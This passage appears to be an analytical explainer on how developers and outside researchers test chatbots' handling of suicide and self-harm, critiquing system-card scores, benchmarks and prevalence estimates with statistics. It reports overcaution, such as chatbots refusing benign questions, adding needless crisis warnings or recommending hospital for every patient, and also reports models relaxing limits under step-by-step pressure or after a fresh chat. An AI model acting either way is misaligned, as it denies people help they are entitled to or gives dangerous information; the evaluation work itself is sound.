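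OpenAI released the model anyway. Its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and the company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users may have used tactics that real users seldom try, or the online experiments may have included too few risky conversations to show the change. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many such conversations the experiments included and how OpenAI found them.

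The score for simulated users is the share of the assistant's messages that complied with policy, so it is a poor guide to how many conversations went well. If errors were independent, a model that complied in 90.1% of its messages would complete only about 35% of ten-reply conversations without a violation, compared with 71% for the older model. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures higher. OpenAI could show the actual figures by also publishing the share of conversations with no violation.

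The table also shows why scores from different tests should not be ranked against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol scores five points higher under the standards for teenagers than on the standard test, even though those standards are stricter in some areas. Additional training for younger users may explain part of this, but the two tests also contain different conversations.

### Safety and helpfulness on one chart

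OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) charts how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Using both measures helps expose models that score well on safety simply by refusing, because a model that became safer only by refusing more would score lower on helpfulness. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored better on both measures than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models.

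Results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, show why the second measure is needed. The model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that some of its higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. These tests covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, but the same problem could arise with self-harm.

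Discussing the chart, OpenAI says Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats. This suggests that its measure of helpfulness covers more than outright refusals. But the discussion is about harmful and legitimate requests in general, so it does not show how often Astra overreacts to harmless messages about suicide.

The company repeats in the card that error rates on its difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic". It also runs these tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect only the model's own replies.

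### Risk that only the context reveals

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger becomes clear only from several messages together. It ran the tests both with and without information from the user's other conversations, and Astra did significantly better than earlier models on every set.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", a feature OpenAI introduced in May 2026. These are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user says on Monday that they intend to die and makes an ambiguous request in a new conversation on Tuesday, the summary lets ChatGPT interpret the request in light of Monday's message.

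In terms of Bayes' rule, an earlier disclosure raises the prior odds that a later message is risk-bearing. The detector with a likelihood ratio of 18 has a precision of 0.9% at a prevalence of 0.05%. If 5% of ambiguous requests from users with a recent disclosure were risk-bearing, the same detector would have a precision of 49% on those requests. The 5% is only an assumption, but the example shows why earlier context can help more than a moderate improvement in reading single messages.

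OpenAI reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases "improved by 50%" in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI does not publish the rates before or after these improvements. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most two-thirds, because the new rate cannot exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most half. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed to respond safely in at least a third of the long test conversations, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult.

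The summaries can also be wrong, and an error in one could affect several later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from many summaries with minor errors, such as a wrong date, or from fewer summaries with more harmful ones, such as a false statement that a user had planned suicide.

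OpenAI checked for side effects by comparing answers with and without the summaries in everyday chats, and found no meaningful user preference. This is reassuring about ordinary use but is a weak test for false alarms. False alarms are most likely to affect users who have a summary and later ask for something harmless, perhaps weeks after they have recovered, and there may be too few of these users to change an average over everyday chats. A more direct test would give the model the same request after a worrying history and after an innocent one, and include cases where the request is harmless despite the worrying history.

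### Anthropic's separate scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports harmful answers about suicide and self-harm separately from needless refusals on the same topics. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic tested it without a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), as an outside developer might use it, and with a nearly final version of the system prompt for its own app, claude.ai.

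| Claude Fable 5.1, suicide and self-harm | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rate: share of risky prompts to which the reply did not facilitate harm | 99.30% (± 0.34%) | 100% |
| Over-refusal rate: share of benign prompts that the model declined to answer | 0% | 0.45% (± 0.34%) |
| Multi-turn test: share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14%) | 94% (± 7%) |

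These figures are for the previous version. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

For the multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. Each conversation passes or fails as a whole, according to a rubric for its subject. Anthropic warns against comparing scores between subjects because the rubrics differ.

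#### Why 99% becomes 60%

Part of the difference, but not all of it, arises because a conversation gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to fail the whole conversation. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of passing, a conversation of ten replies would pass 93% of the time, and the pass rate would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies.

The simulated user also makes the task harder by steering the model step by step, while a single prompt allows only one attempt. Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations on various subjects, the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

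The two tests also have different standards. In the single-turn test, a reply passes if it does not facilitate harm, but in the multi-turn test the model has to behave appropriately throughout. Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, and sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These statements always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards human support. Such a reply might well pass the single-turn test but cause a conversation to fail the multi-turn test. Anthropic does not report how many failed conversations contained such statements.

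OpenAI's 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of messages, while Anthropic's 60% for Claude is a share of conversations, so the figures do not show that ChatGPT is safer. If each of a model's replies had a 95% chance of being appropriate and errors were independent, the model would pass about 60% of ten-reply conversations. The two companies' tests also use different simulated users and rules.

#### What the system prompt changes

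The multi-turn score rises from 60% to 94% with the claude.ai prompt. Before launch, Anthropic had added an instruction to the prompt that steers Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even if the user says it is. The prompt already included an instruction not to suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort.

The 94% may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic wrote the new instruction after its reviewers had seen the model's weaknesses. If it then tested the instruction on the same simulated users, the score partly reflects how well the instruction fits those users. The same problem arises when developers adjust a detector's threshold on the test set. New scenarios, written by people who had not seen the instruction, would be a fairer test.

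The prompt protects only people who use Anthropic's app. A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude has to write its own instructions. If those don't cover self-harm, the 60% is a closer estimate of how its chatbot would perform. Anthropic encourages these developers to add comparable safeguards. It has relied on prompt changes before. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai prompt had largely fixed the problem.

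The prompt also works somewhat like a lower threshold in a detector, raising the harmless rate by 0.7 percentage points and the over-refusal rate by 0.45. In 1,000 risky and 1,000 benign prompts like those in the tests, it would prevent about seven harmful replies and cause four or five needless refusals. If benign questions about suicide were ten times as common as risky ones, it would cause about 45 needless refusals for the same seven harmful replies prevented. Many people would still accept that trade-off, because a harmful reply can contribute to a death, while someone who gets a refusal can look for the information elsewhere.

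#### What a margin of 14 points means

If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, as is usual, they reveal roughly how many conversations Anthropic used. For a pass rate p and n independent conversations, the margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

Solving for n with a pass rate of 0.60 and a margin of 0.14 gives:

n = 0.60 × 0.40 × (1.96 / 0.14)² ≈ 47

The number of conversations was probably 50. Every score in the multi-turn table with a margin of 14 points is an even percentage, as it would be if each conversation counted for two percentage points. If so, Fable 5.1 failed 20 of 50 conversations without a system prompt and 3 of 50 on claude.ai, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

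Most differences between models are much smaller:

| Multi-turn score without a system prompt | Appropriate | Likely number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9%) | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10%) | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14%) | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14%) | 50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14%) | 50 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 probably have twice as many conversations because Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning for models that offer both. Like their successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, so the four-point difference between the two is most likely noise. Fable 5.1's six-point lead over Mythos 5 has a margin of error of about 19 points, and Anthropic describes the two models' overall performance in this area as comparable. Anthropic would need more than 1,000 conversations per model to detect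 a true six-point difference with 80% power.

The real uncertainty may be larger, because several conversations can come from the same scenario. In its new tests of influence operations, Anthropic generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. If it built the self-harm test the same way, the 50 conversations would come from five scenarios, and a model that handled one scenario badly could fail most of the ten conversations generated from it. The same problem arises when hundreds of posts come from only 32 authors.

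The single-turn results are based on more data. A harmless rate of 99.30% with a margin of 0.34 points implies about 2,300 replies in seven languages, about 16 of them harmful. If the test on claude.ai was equally large, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.13%, or one harmful reply in 770, despite the score of 100%.

Failures are so rare that if the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless replies as harmful, those mistakes would account for about five of every seven failures in the single-turn test. Such mistakes are plausible because Anthropic deliberately grades its general tests of harmful requests conservatively. People could correct these mistakes by reading only the replies marked as failures, but finding harmful replies that the grader had passed would take much more reading.

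### How the scores correspond to recall and false positives

Developers' tests of replies use different names for quantities that also appear in detection:

| Score for replies | Share of what | Closest measure in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rate, safe completion rate | Replies to risky prompts | Recall |
| Over-refusal rate | Replies to benign prompts | False-positive rate |
| Multi-turn appropriate rate | Conversations with a simulated user at risk | Recall per conversation, roughly |
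| No published score | Replies that treat the user as being at risk | Precision |

The harmless rate is calculated only on risky messages, like recall, and the over-refusal rate only on messages without risk, like the false-positive rate, so neither changes when risky messages become rarer. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both. A model that answered everything would have an over-refusal rate of 0%, but its harmless rate would fall with every dangerous request it fulfilled. Publishing the two rates separately therefore avoids the main problem with accuracy, which can be high when risk is rare even if a model handles every risky message badly.

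A harmless rate of 99.3% should not be read as a recall of 99.3%, however, because a reply can be harmless without showing that the model noticed the risk. If a user mentions wanting to die while asking for help with an essay, and the model only corrects the essay, the reply facilitates no harm, but a detector that ignored the same message would have missed the risk. Such replies may be common, at least in some models. In the independent clinical evaluation described earlier, most first replies to mentions of past suicidal thoughts did not acknowledge the risk.

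### False alarms that the scores leave out

A model can also overreact without refusing. If a student asks how a novel portrays suicide, the model might answer the question and then add two paragraphs urging the student to call a helpline. Anthropic's over-refusal rate would not count this response, because the model engaged with the question. But the model treated a student who showed no sign of risk as being at risk, which would be a false alarm in a detector.

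When prevalence is low, even a small tendency to offer crisis resources needlessly means that most offers are needless. Suppose a model offers crisis resources in 95% of its replies to risk-bearing messages and in 1% of its replies to all others. At a prevalence of 0.05%, it would make about 21 needless offers for every appropriate one, a precision of 4.5%. The same model could have a harmless rate of 99% and an over-refusal rate of zero.

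Developers could estimate this precision with Opitz's formula, using a program to count how many replies in live traffic offer crisis resources. The benign prompts in Anthropic's self-harm test can't replace that count because they all concern suicide or self-harm. This makes them harder than ordinary messages, and they show little about how often a model brings up suicide when someone asks about something else.

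A single grade for a whole conversation can combine both kinds of error. A conversation may be graded inappropriate because the model missed a disclosure or because it kept repeating a helpline number to someone who wanted to talk. Two models could each fail 20 of 50 conversations, one by doing too little and the other by doing too much, and get the same score. F1 also combines the two errors, but researchers can look up the precision and recall behind it. Anthropic's reviewers describe in words the kinds of failure they saw, and a count of each kind would let readers separate the two errors. OpenAI's figures for "undesired" answers have the same limitation.

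### Scores from different years

OpenAI and Anthropic change their tests between releases, so readers can't track a score from one document to the next. OpenAI reported a score of 93.3% for self-harm intent in October 2025. In August 2026, the first model in its table of self-harm results, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 84.6%. The two figures come from tests with different categories, and possibly different conversations and graders, so the lower score doesn't show that ChatGPT became less safe. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, and Anthropic attributes changes in its older models' results to "routine evaluation updates".

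The companies partly solve this by running some older models on each new test. In the August 2026 table, for example, successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 84.4%, 87.5% and 93.7% on the same self-harm test. Such comparisons are sound, but each covers only the few models in its table.

OpenAI introduced its difficult conversations for a good reason. Models had come close to perfect scores on the earlier ones, so those no longer showed much progress. But if a company keeps adding conversations that its current models fail, its scores can stay around 90% for years, whether the model improves or gets worse in ways the new conversations don't cover. If the company kept part of each test unchanged and reported that part separately, readers could tell which had happened, until models passed nearly all of it.

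## Outside researchers' tests of chatbots

Developers change their test prompts between releases and rarely publish them. Outside researchers can put the same public questions to several companies' chatbots, and other teams can repeat the test on newer models. For example, three studies have now used the same set of 30 questions about suicide.

### Thirty questions at five levels of risk

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published the first of these studies, *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They put questions to chatbots, some about statistics or policy, some about suicide attempts, and some about how to support a person with suicidal thoughts. Three psychiatrists and ten psychologists rated how much harm a direct answer to each question could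 do, on a five-point scale from very low to very high (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a follow-up by the same team).

McBain's team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly. For the lowest- and highest-risk questions, the results were mostly what clinicians would want. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reported that GPT-4o mini and Claude answered every very-low-risk question every time, and that no chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk one.

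The chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports that the odds of a direct answer were twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, and about a tenth as high for Gemini as for ChatGPT.

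ChatGPT seems to have reacted to a question's subject more than to its risk. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) note in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that it declined every question that asked for support or advice, including a low-risk one about where to find help online. Yet it answered some questions about how lethal different methods are. Making such a chatbot more or less cautious overall would not fix this, because it would still withhold help from some users while giving others dangerous information. Changing the threshold would likewise not fix a detector that ranks texts in the wrong order.

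### Why a low average can mislead

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues, from Slingshot AI and two universities, repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models and on Slingshot's own chatbot, Ash. They asked each question 100 times, as before, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were direct. They tested Ash's conversational model without its separate detector, and the OpenAI models without a system prompt.

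On average, GPT-5 answered 54% of the questions directly, GPT-5.1 68%, GPT-5.2 60% and Ash 11%. The study's abstract lists the averages for GPT-5 and Ash among its rates of "enabling or harmful content". But they include answers to harmless questions, as the results by risk level show:

| Risk of a direct answer | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
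| Low | 5 | 89% | 93% | 92% | 27% |
| Medium | 10 | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 5 | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 6 | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All questions | 30 | 54% | 68% | 60% | 11% |

Ash almost never answered the most dangerous questions, but it also answered only 5% of the safest. An ideal chatbot that answered all nine questions at the two lowest risk levels and none of the 11 at the two highest would have an average answer rate between 30% and 63%, depending on how many medium-risk questions it answered. Ash's average of 11% is below that range. GPT-5's 54% is within it, but GPT-5 also answered a third of the high-risk questions.

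Counting a withheld answer as a flag makes the two kinds of error easier to see. Recall is then the share of replies to high- and very-high-risk questions that withheld an answer, and the false-positive rate is the same share for low- and very-low-risk questions. The table leaves out the medium level, where the right response is less clear. Two of the ten medium-risk questions ask for advice for someone with suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot that declined to give any would be failing that person.

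| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57% | 4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 4% | 85% |
| Ash | 99.9% | 83% | 59% |
| A chatbot that answers nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |

By this measure Ash was closer to a chatbot that answers nothing than to any of the OpenAI models. GPT-5's rate of direct answers fell at every step from very low to very high risk, while Ash answered low- and medium-risk questions more often than very-low-risk ones. These figures don't support Stamatis and colleagues' claim that Ash adjusted its directness to the level of risk more appropriately.

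Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but a company that makes a mental-health app could reasonably care more about dangerous answers. Its users may also be more likely to be at risk than ChatGPT's, which would make caution more sensible. Some replies counted as indirect may have been kind and useful. But the low-risk questions include how to help a friend who may be suicidal, which users of such an app might well ask.

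### The same questions in apps and through APIs

In March 2026, the RAND team put the 30 questions to five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. The team asked each model every question 100 times in the company's own consumer app and 100 times through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build products on the model. Of the 30,000 replies, 70% were direct.

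| Direct answers, all five models | Consumer apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very low, low and medium risk | 84.0% | 93.3% |
| All questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

Cantor and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a model that is safe in its maker's app will be equally safe in other products. The third row, calculated from their totals, shows that the apps withheld 16% of answers at the three lower risk levels, compared with 7% through the API. That increase is modest given that the apps withheld about half of the high-risk answers instead of a fifth, and it is much smaller than the increase for Ash. Gemini was an exception and gave direct answers slightly more often in its app than through the API.

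GPT-4o mini sorted the replies, and its labels matched the human coders' on 289 of 300 sampled replies. The researchers hid the chatbot's name from the model but gave it each question's risk level, which could have biased its sorting. The human coders did not know the risk level, so the close match suggests that any bias was small.

Such results go out of date quickly. In the 2025 study, Gemini was by far the least likely of the three original chatbots to answer directly. In the new study, it answered directly 74% of the time, compared with 65% for ChatGPT, so a parent or regulator relying on the older study would have had the order wrong.

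### Tests that every model passes

*SimpleSafetyTests*, a 2023 set of plainly dangerous requests, is now saturated, meaning that models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Stamatis and colleagues ran its prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders 2,000 times on each model. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 responded safely every time, and Ash did so all but once.

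GPT-5.1 got a perfect score on this test and directly answered 79% of the high-risk questions in the RAND set. A test on which good models score at or near the maximum can still catch a new model that has become much worse, but it is little help in judging which of two good models is safer. The 2,000 safe replies also don't show that failures are very rare, because they came from only 20 prompts. If a model failed on 10% of all the dangerous requests people might make, a random sample of 20 requests would miss all of those failures about one time in eight.

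Elbarbary and colleagues describe a test of 29 commercial chatbots in which none met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. This is a serious finding about the products, but because all of them failed, the pass mark can't show which is the least bad.

### Tests with no harmless cases

Another weakness of *SimpleSafetyTests* is that a model that refused every request would pass it. Tests that include only distressed users have the same weakness, even when they grade replies in more detail.

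In September 2026, the mental-health firm October tested its assistant Luna, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 scripted messages. The messages fall into five groups of 20: passive suicidal thoughts, active thoughts, a crisis with a plan, indirect behavioural signs, and ambiguous language. No group consists of harmless messages. A second OpenAI model graded the assistant's replies on detection, empathy, safety action and tone.

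October's *Risk of Harm Detection* (2026) reports that Luna passed on 99 of the 100 test messages. In 29 of those cases, a moderation filter intercepted the message and sent a standard emergency response, which the test automatically scored as a pass. Luna itself answered the other 71 messages and passed on 70. The two pass rates are nearly the same, so the automatic passes hardly inflated the result. The more serious problem is that a filter that intercepted every message, including harmless ones, would have scored 100%. October discloses the 29 interceptions and says that the test did not cover longer conversations.

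Luna failed only one case, a message about recording future messages for a niece. It treated the recordings as an ordinary project and did not ask whether they might be a farewell. Most people who record messages for a relative are not suicidal, so a chatbot that asked all of them about suicide would pass this case but raise many false alarms. October's test could not detect those false alarms.

Another team put 180 prompts to six chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the replies for five behaviours, such as acknowledging the risk and naming a specific resource. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* describes the prompts as simulating crises such as suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and abuse. Saltz and Leibowicz report that few of the chatbots consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Checking for these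 behaviours shows whether a reply is useful as well as harmless, but a chatbot would get full marks if it included all five in every reply, whatever the user had written.

Including people at lower risk in a test can show whether a chatbot overreacts. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study of veterans in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every patient, whatever their level of risk. If all the patients had been in acute danger, its recommendations would have looked correct.

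### Conversations that clinicians rate

VERA-MH, an open-source test from the American mental-health company Spring Health, grades chatbots on whole conversations. A language model plays a user with a given history and level of risk, and a language-model judge grades the chatbot on five things: whether it noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. The possible grades are best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

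In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked the grading by having six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. Pairs of clinicians gave the same grade 83% of the time, compared with 71% to 77% for the experts in OpenAI's study. The clinicians' training, their shared employer (Spring Health) and a form that breaks each grade into specific questions probably helped them agree. Still, their most common disagreement was between the grades of best practice and high potential for harm.

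The chatbots' most frequent serious failure was not asking clearly about suicidal thoughts or safety. The LLM judge found this failure in 45 of the 90 conversations, but found that the chatbots shared information about possible methods in only two. A test that counted only harmful information would have missed nearly all of these failures, and developers' harmless rates could miss them for the same reason.

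#### How good the judge is

The four LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.77 to 0.82 depending on the model. They were less good at finding the worst behaviour, matching between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' grades of high potential for harm.

The judge's false alarms will matter more as chatbots improve. In this sample, clinicians chose the grade "high potential for harm" 24% of the time. When a clinician chose one of the two milder grades, the GPT-4o judge chose high potential for harm about 6% of the time. Suppose clinicians gave a better chatbot the high-harm grade only 1% of the time, and the judge caught 80% of those cases with the same 6% false-positive rate. The judge would then give the high-harm grade about 7% of the time, and would be wrong in about seven in eight of those cases. Clinicians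 would have to check them before anyone could compare two good chatbots.

Clinicians found the simulated users' communication "somewhat realistic" and complained of repetition. The simulated users also often disclosed more or less than instructed, matching the intended level in only 36.5% of ratings. This weakens the test for users who hint at suicidal thoughts, where it is most needed because they are the hardest to recognise.

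#### How VERA-MH counts false alarms

The newer version, which Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe in *VERA-MH*, has 100 user profiles instead of ten. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk, and ten are at no risk. At the recommended two conversations per profile, a chatbot has 180 conversations with users at risk and 20 with users at no risk.

Those 20 harmless cases are an improvement on tests with none, but they are too few to measure false alarms. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The grading also gives false alarms little weight. In the version that Bentley's team checked, raising suicide with a user who had shown no sign of risk counted as suboptimal at worst, a grade that also covers repetitive replies. In the newer version, conversations that the judge rates as showing no risk do not affect the main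 percentages.

Belli and colleagues ran the new version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score, which makes it harder to say which model did best but distinguishes different kinds of failure. Spring Health has nevertheless publicised a score of 82 out of 100 for its own AI and says it beat general-purpose chatbots. The company helped write the test, and it changed its AI's instructions after an earlier, lower score. The changes may well have made the product safer, but a score on the same test can't show how much of the gain would carry over to other users.

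For a similar benchmark from the company mpathic, 50 clinicians designed 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. The company acknowledged in an announcement carried by WBOC that no model led on every measure. A buyer who cared only about avoiding harm might choose a different model than a buyer who also wanted useful support.

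### What repetition and risk levels can show

Asking a question 100 times reveals failures that a single trial could easily miss. GPT-5.1 answered very-high-risk questions directly 14% of the time, almost entirely because of one question, which it answered directly 81 times out of 100. A single trial of that question would have had about a one-in-five chance of missing the failure. If a chatbot answers a question dangerously 1% of the time, a single trial will almost always miss the problem, while 100 trials have a 63% chance of catching it at least once.

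However, repeating questions does not add new ones, and the RAND set has only five high-risk questions. If a chatbot switched from never answering one of them to always answering it, its score at that level would rise by 20 percentage points. The original finding about the middle levels is also less certain, because with so few questions at each level, a real difference between levels could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Researchers would learn more from writing 100 more questions than from asking the existing 30 another 100 times.

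Grading questions by risk lets researchers tell dangerous answers from needless refusals. But a hand-written set of questions can't show how often either happens in use, because its authors chose how many questions to include at each risk level. If one in ten real questions came from the two highest levels and the rest from the two lowest, 61% of GPT-5's refusals would be responses to risky questions, compared with only 12% of Ash's. Both percentages would be lower if risky questions were rarer. Calculating the real percentages would require knowing what share of users' questions falls at each level.

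Cantor's team also ran each of the 30 questions in a fresh session, with the chatbots' memory switched off wherever possible, to keep the trials independent. This is good experimental practice, but it cannot detect a failure that testers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media found by using Claude as a teenager might. After the testers had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give them detailed information about harmful substances, but it sometimes answered when they asked again in a new chat. Common Sense Media's *Claude* gives no rate for this failure.

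## What companies report from live conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can measure how often its users write about suicide, which a hand-written test can't show. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

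These small shares represent many people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's then 800 million weekly users and got about 1.2 million. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same share of 900 million would be 1.35 million, but the share may have changed since October.

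Dawn's headline makes a stronger claim than OpenAI did. The estimate counts users whose conversations OpenAI's measurement system flagged for signs of *potential* planning or intent, and some of those flags will be wrong. It also leaves out users who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

A weekly share also doesn't show how many users disclose suicidal intent over a longer period. If the user base stayed the same, the share over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people disclosed intent every week, to 7.8%, or 52 times as high, if different people did so each week.

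### False positives in exchange for recall

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods improve and its users' behaviour changes. In a footnote, it says it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

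Suppose such a test has a recall and a specificity of 99.9%, and 100 people in a million have the disease. The test finds nearly all of them, but it also flags about 1,000 healthy people. Treating every positive test as a case would therefore give about 11 times the true number of sick people.

OpenAI does not report how many false positives it accepted, or whether it subtracted them before publishing the 0.15% figure. If the figure is the share of users its system flagged, the true prevalence could be very different.

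### Correcting a flagged share for errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their usual solution, the Rogan–Gladen correction, follows from the definitions of recall and specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

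prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The table applies this to a flagged share of 0.15%. OpenAI has not published the recall or specificity of its measurement, so the values here are assumptions.

| Assumed specificity | Prevalence if recall is 90% | Users, out of 800 million | Share of flags that are right | Prevalence if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
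| 100% | 0.17% | 1.33 million | 100% | 0.30% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 890,000 | 67% | 0.20% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 440,000 | 33% | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

At a specificity of 99.85%, the system would wrongly flag 0.15% of harmless users, so false alarms would account for the whole estimate. At any lower specificity, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which means such a system could not have produced so few flags.

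The true prevalence could also be higher than 0.15%, because missed cases lower the estimate while false alarms raise it. With a recall of 67% and a specificity of 99.95%, the flagged share would almost exactly match the true prevalence, even though a third of the flags were wrong.

A larger sample would not remove this uncertainty. In a random sample of a million users, the margin of sampling error on a share of 0.15% is less than 0.01 percentage points. Lowering the assumed specificity from 99.95% to 99.9% changes the corrected estimate by more than five times that margin.

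The message figure is lower, so it depends even more on specificity. If 0.05% is the share of messages flagged, false alarms alone could account for all of it at a specificity of 99.95%. OpenAI's public moderation model raised one false alarm in the 900 ordinary messages that Nelson and colleagues used, a rate of 0.11%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than twice as many ChatGPT messages as OpenAI counts as showing risk. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but OpenAI probably used a more specific detector, checked the flags a second time or corrected the total.

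Keeping the false-positive rate per user low is also hard, because each user sends many messages. Suppose a harmless user sends 50 messages a week and counts as a false alarm after one wrong flag. If errors were independent, the system could wrongly flag only about one message in 100,000 to keep false alarms to 0.05% of harmless users. The real requirement is probably less strict, because errors tend to fall on the same users and explicit statements of intent are easier to recognise than hints.

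Small changes in a detector can also look like changes in users. Suppose true prevalence stays at 0.11% and recall stays at 90%. If an update lowered specificity from 99.95% to 99.9%, the flagged share would rise from 0.15% to 0.20%. A reader who saw only the published estimates might conclude that the number of suicidal users had risen by a third.

Rearranging Opitz's formula gives a way to estimate prevalence without knowing specificity to a hundredth of a percentage point:

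prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

To estimate precision, clinicians could read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, which would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. If they agreed with two-thirds of the flags, at least 0.10% of users would be risk-bearing. Estimating recall would require searching unflagged conversations for users the system missed. OpenAI may have estimated both internally, but its post reports neither.

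The same doubts apply to OpenAI's estimates for other problems. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. If the 0.01% is the share of messages flagged, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce it even with no true cases.

### The 65% fall in non-compliant replies

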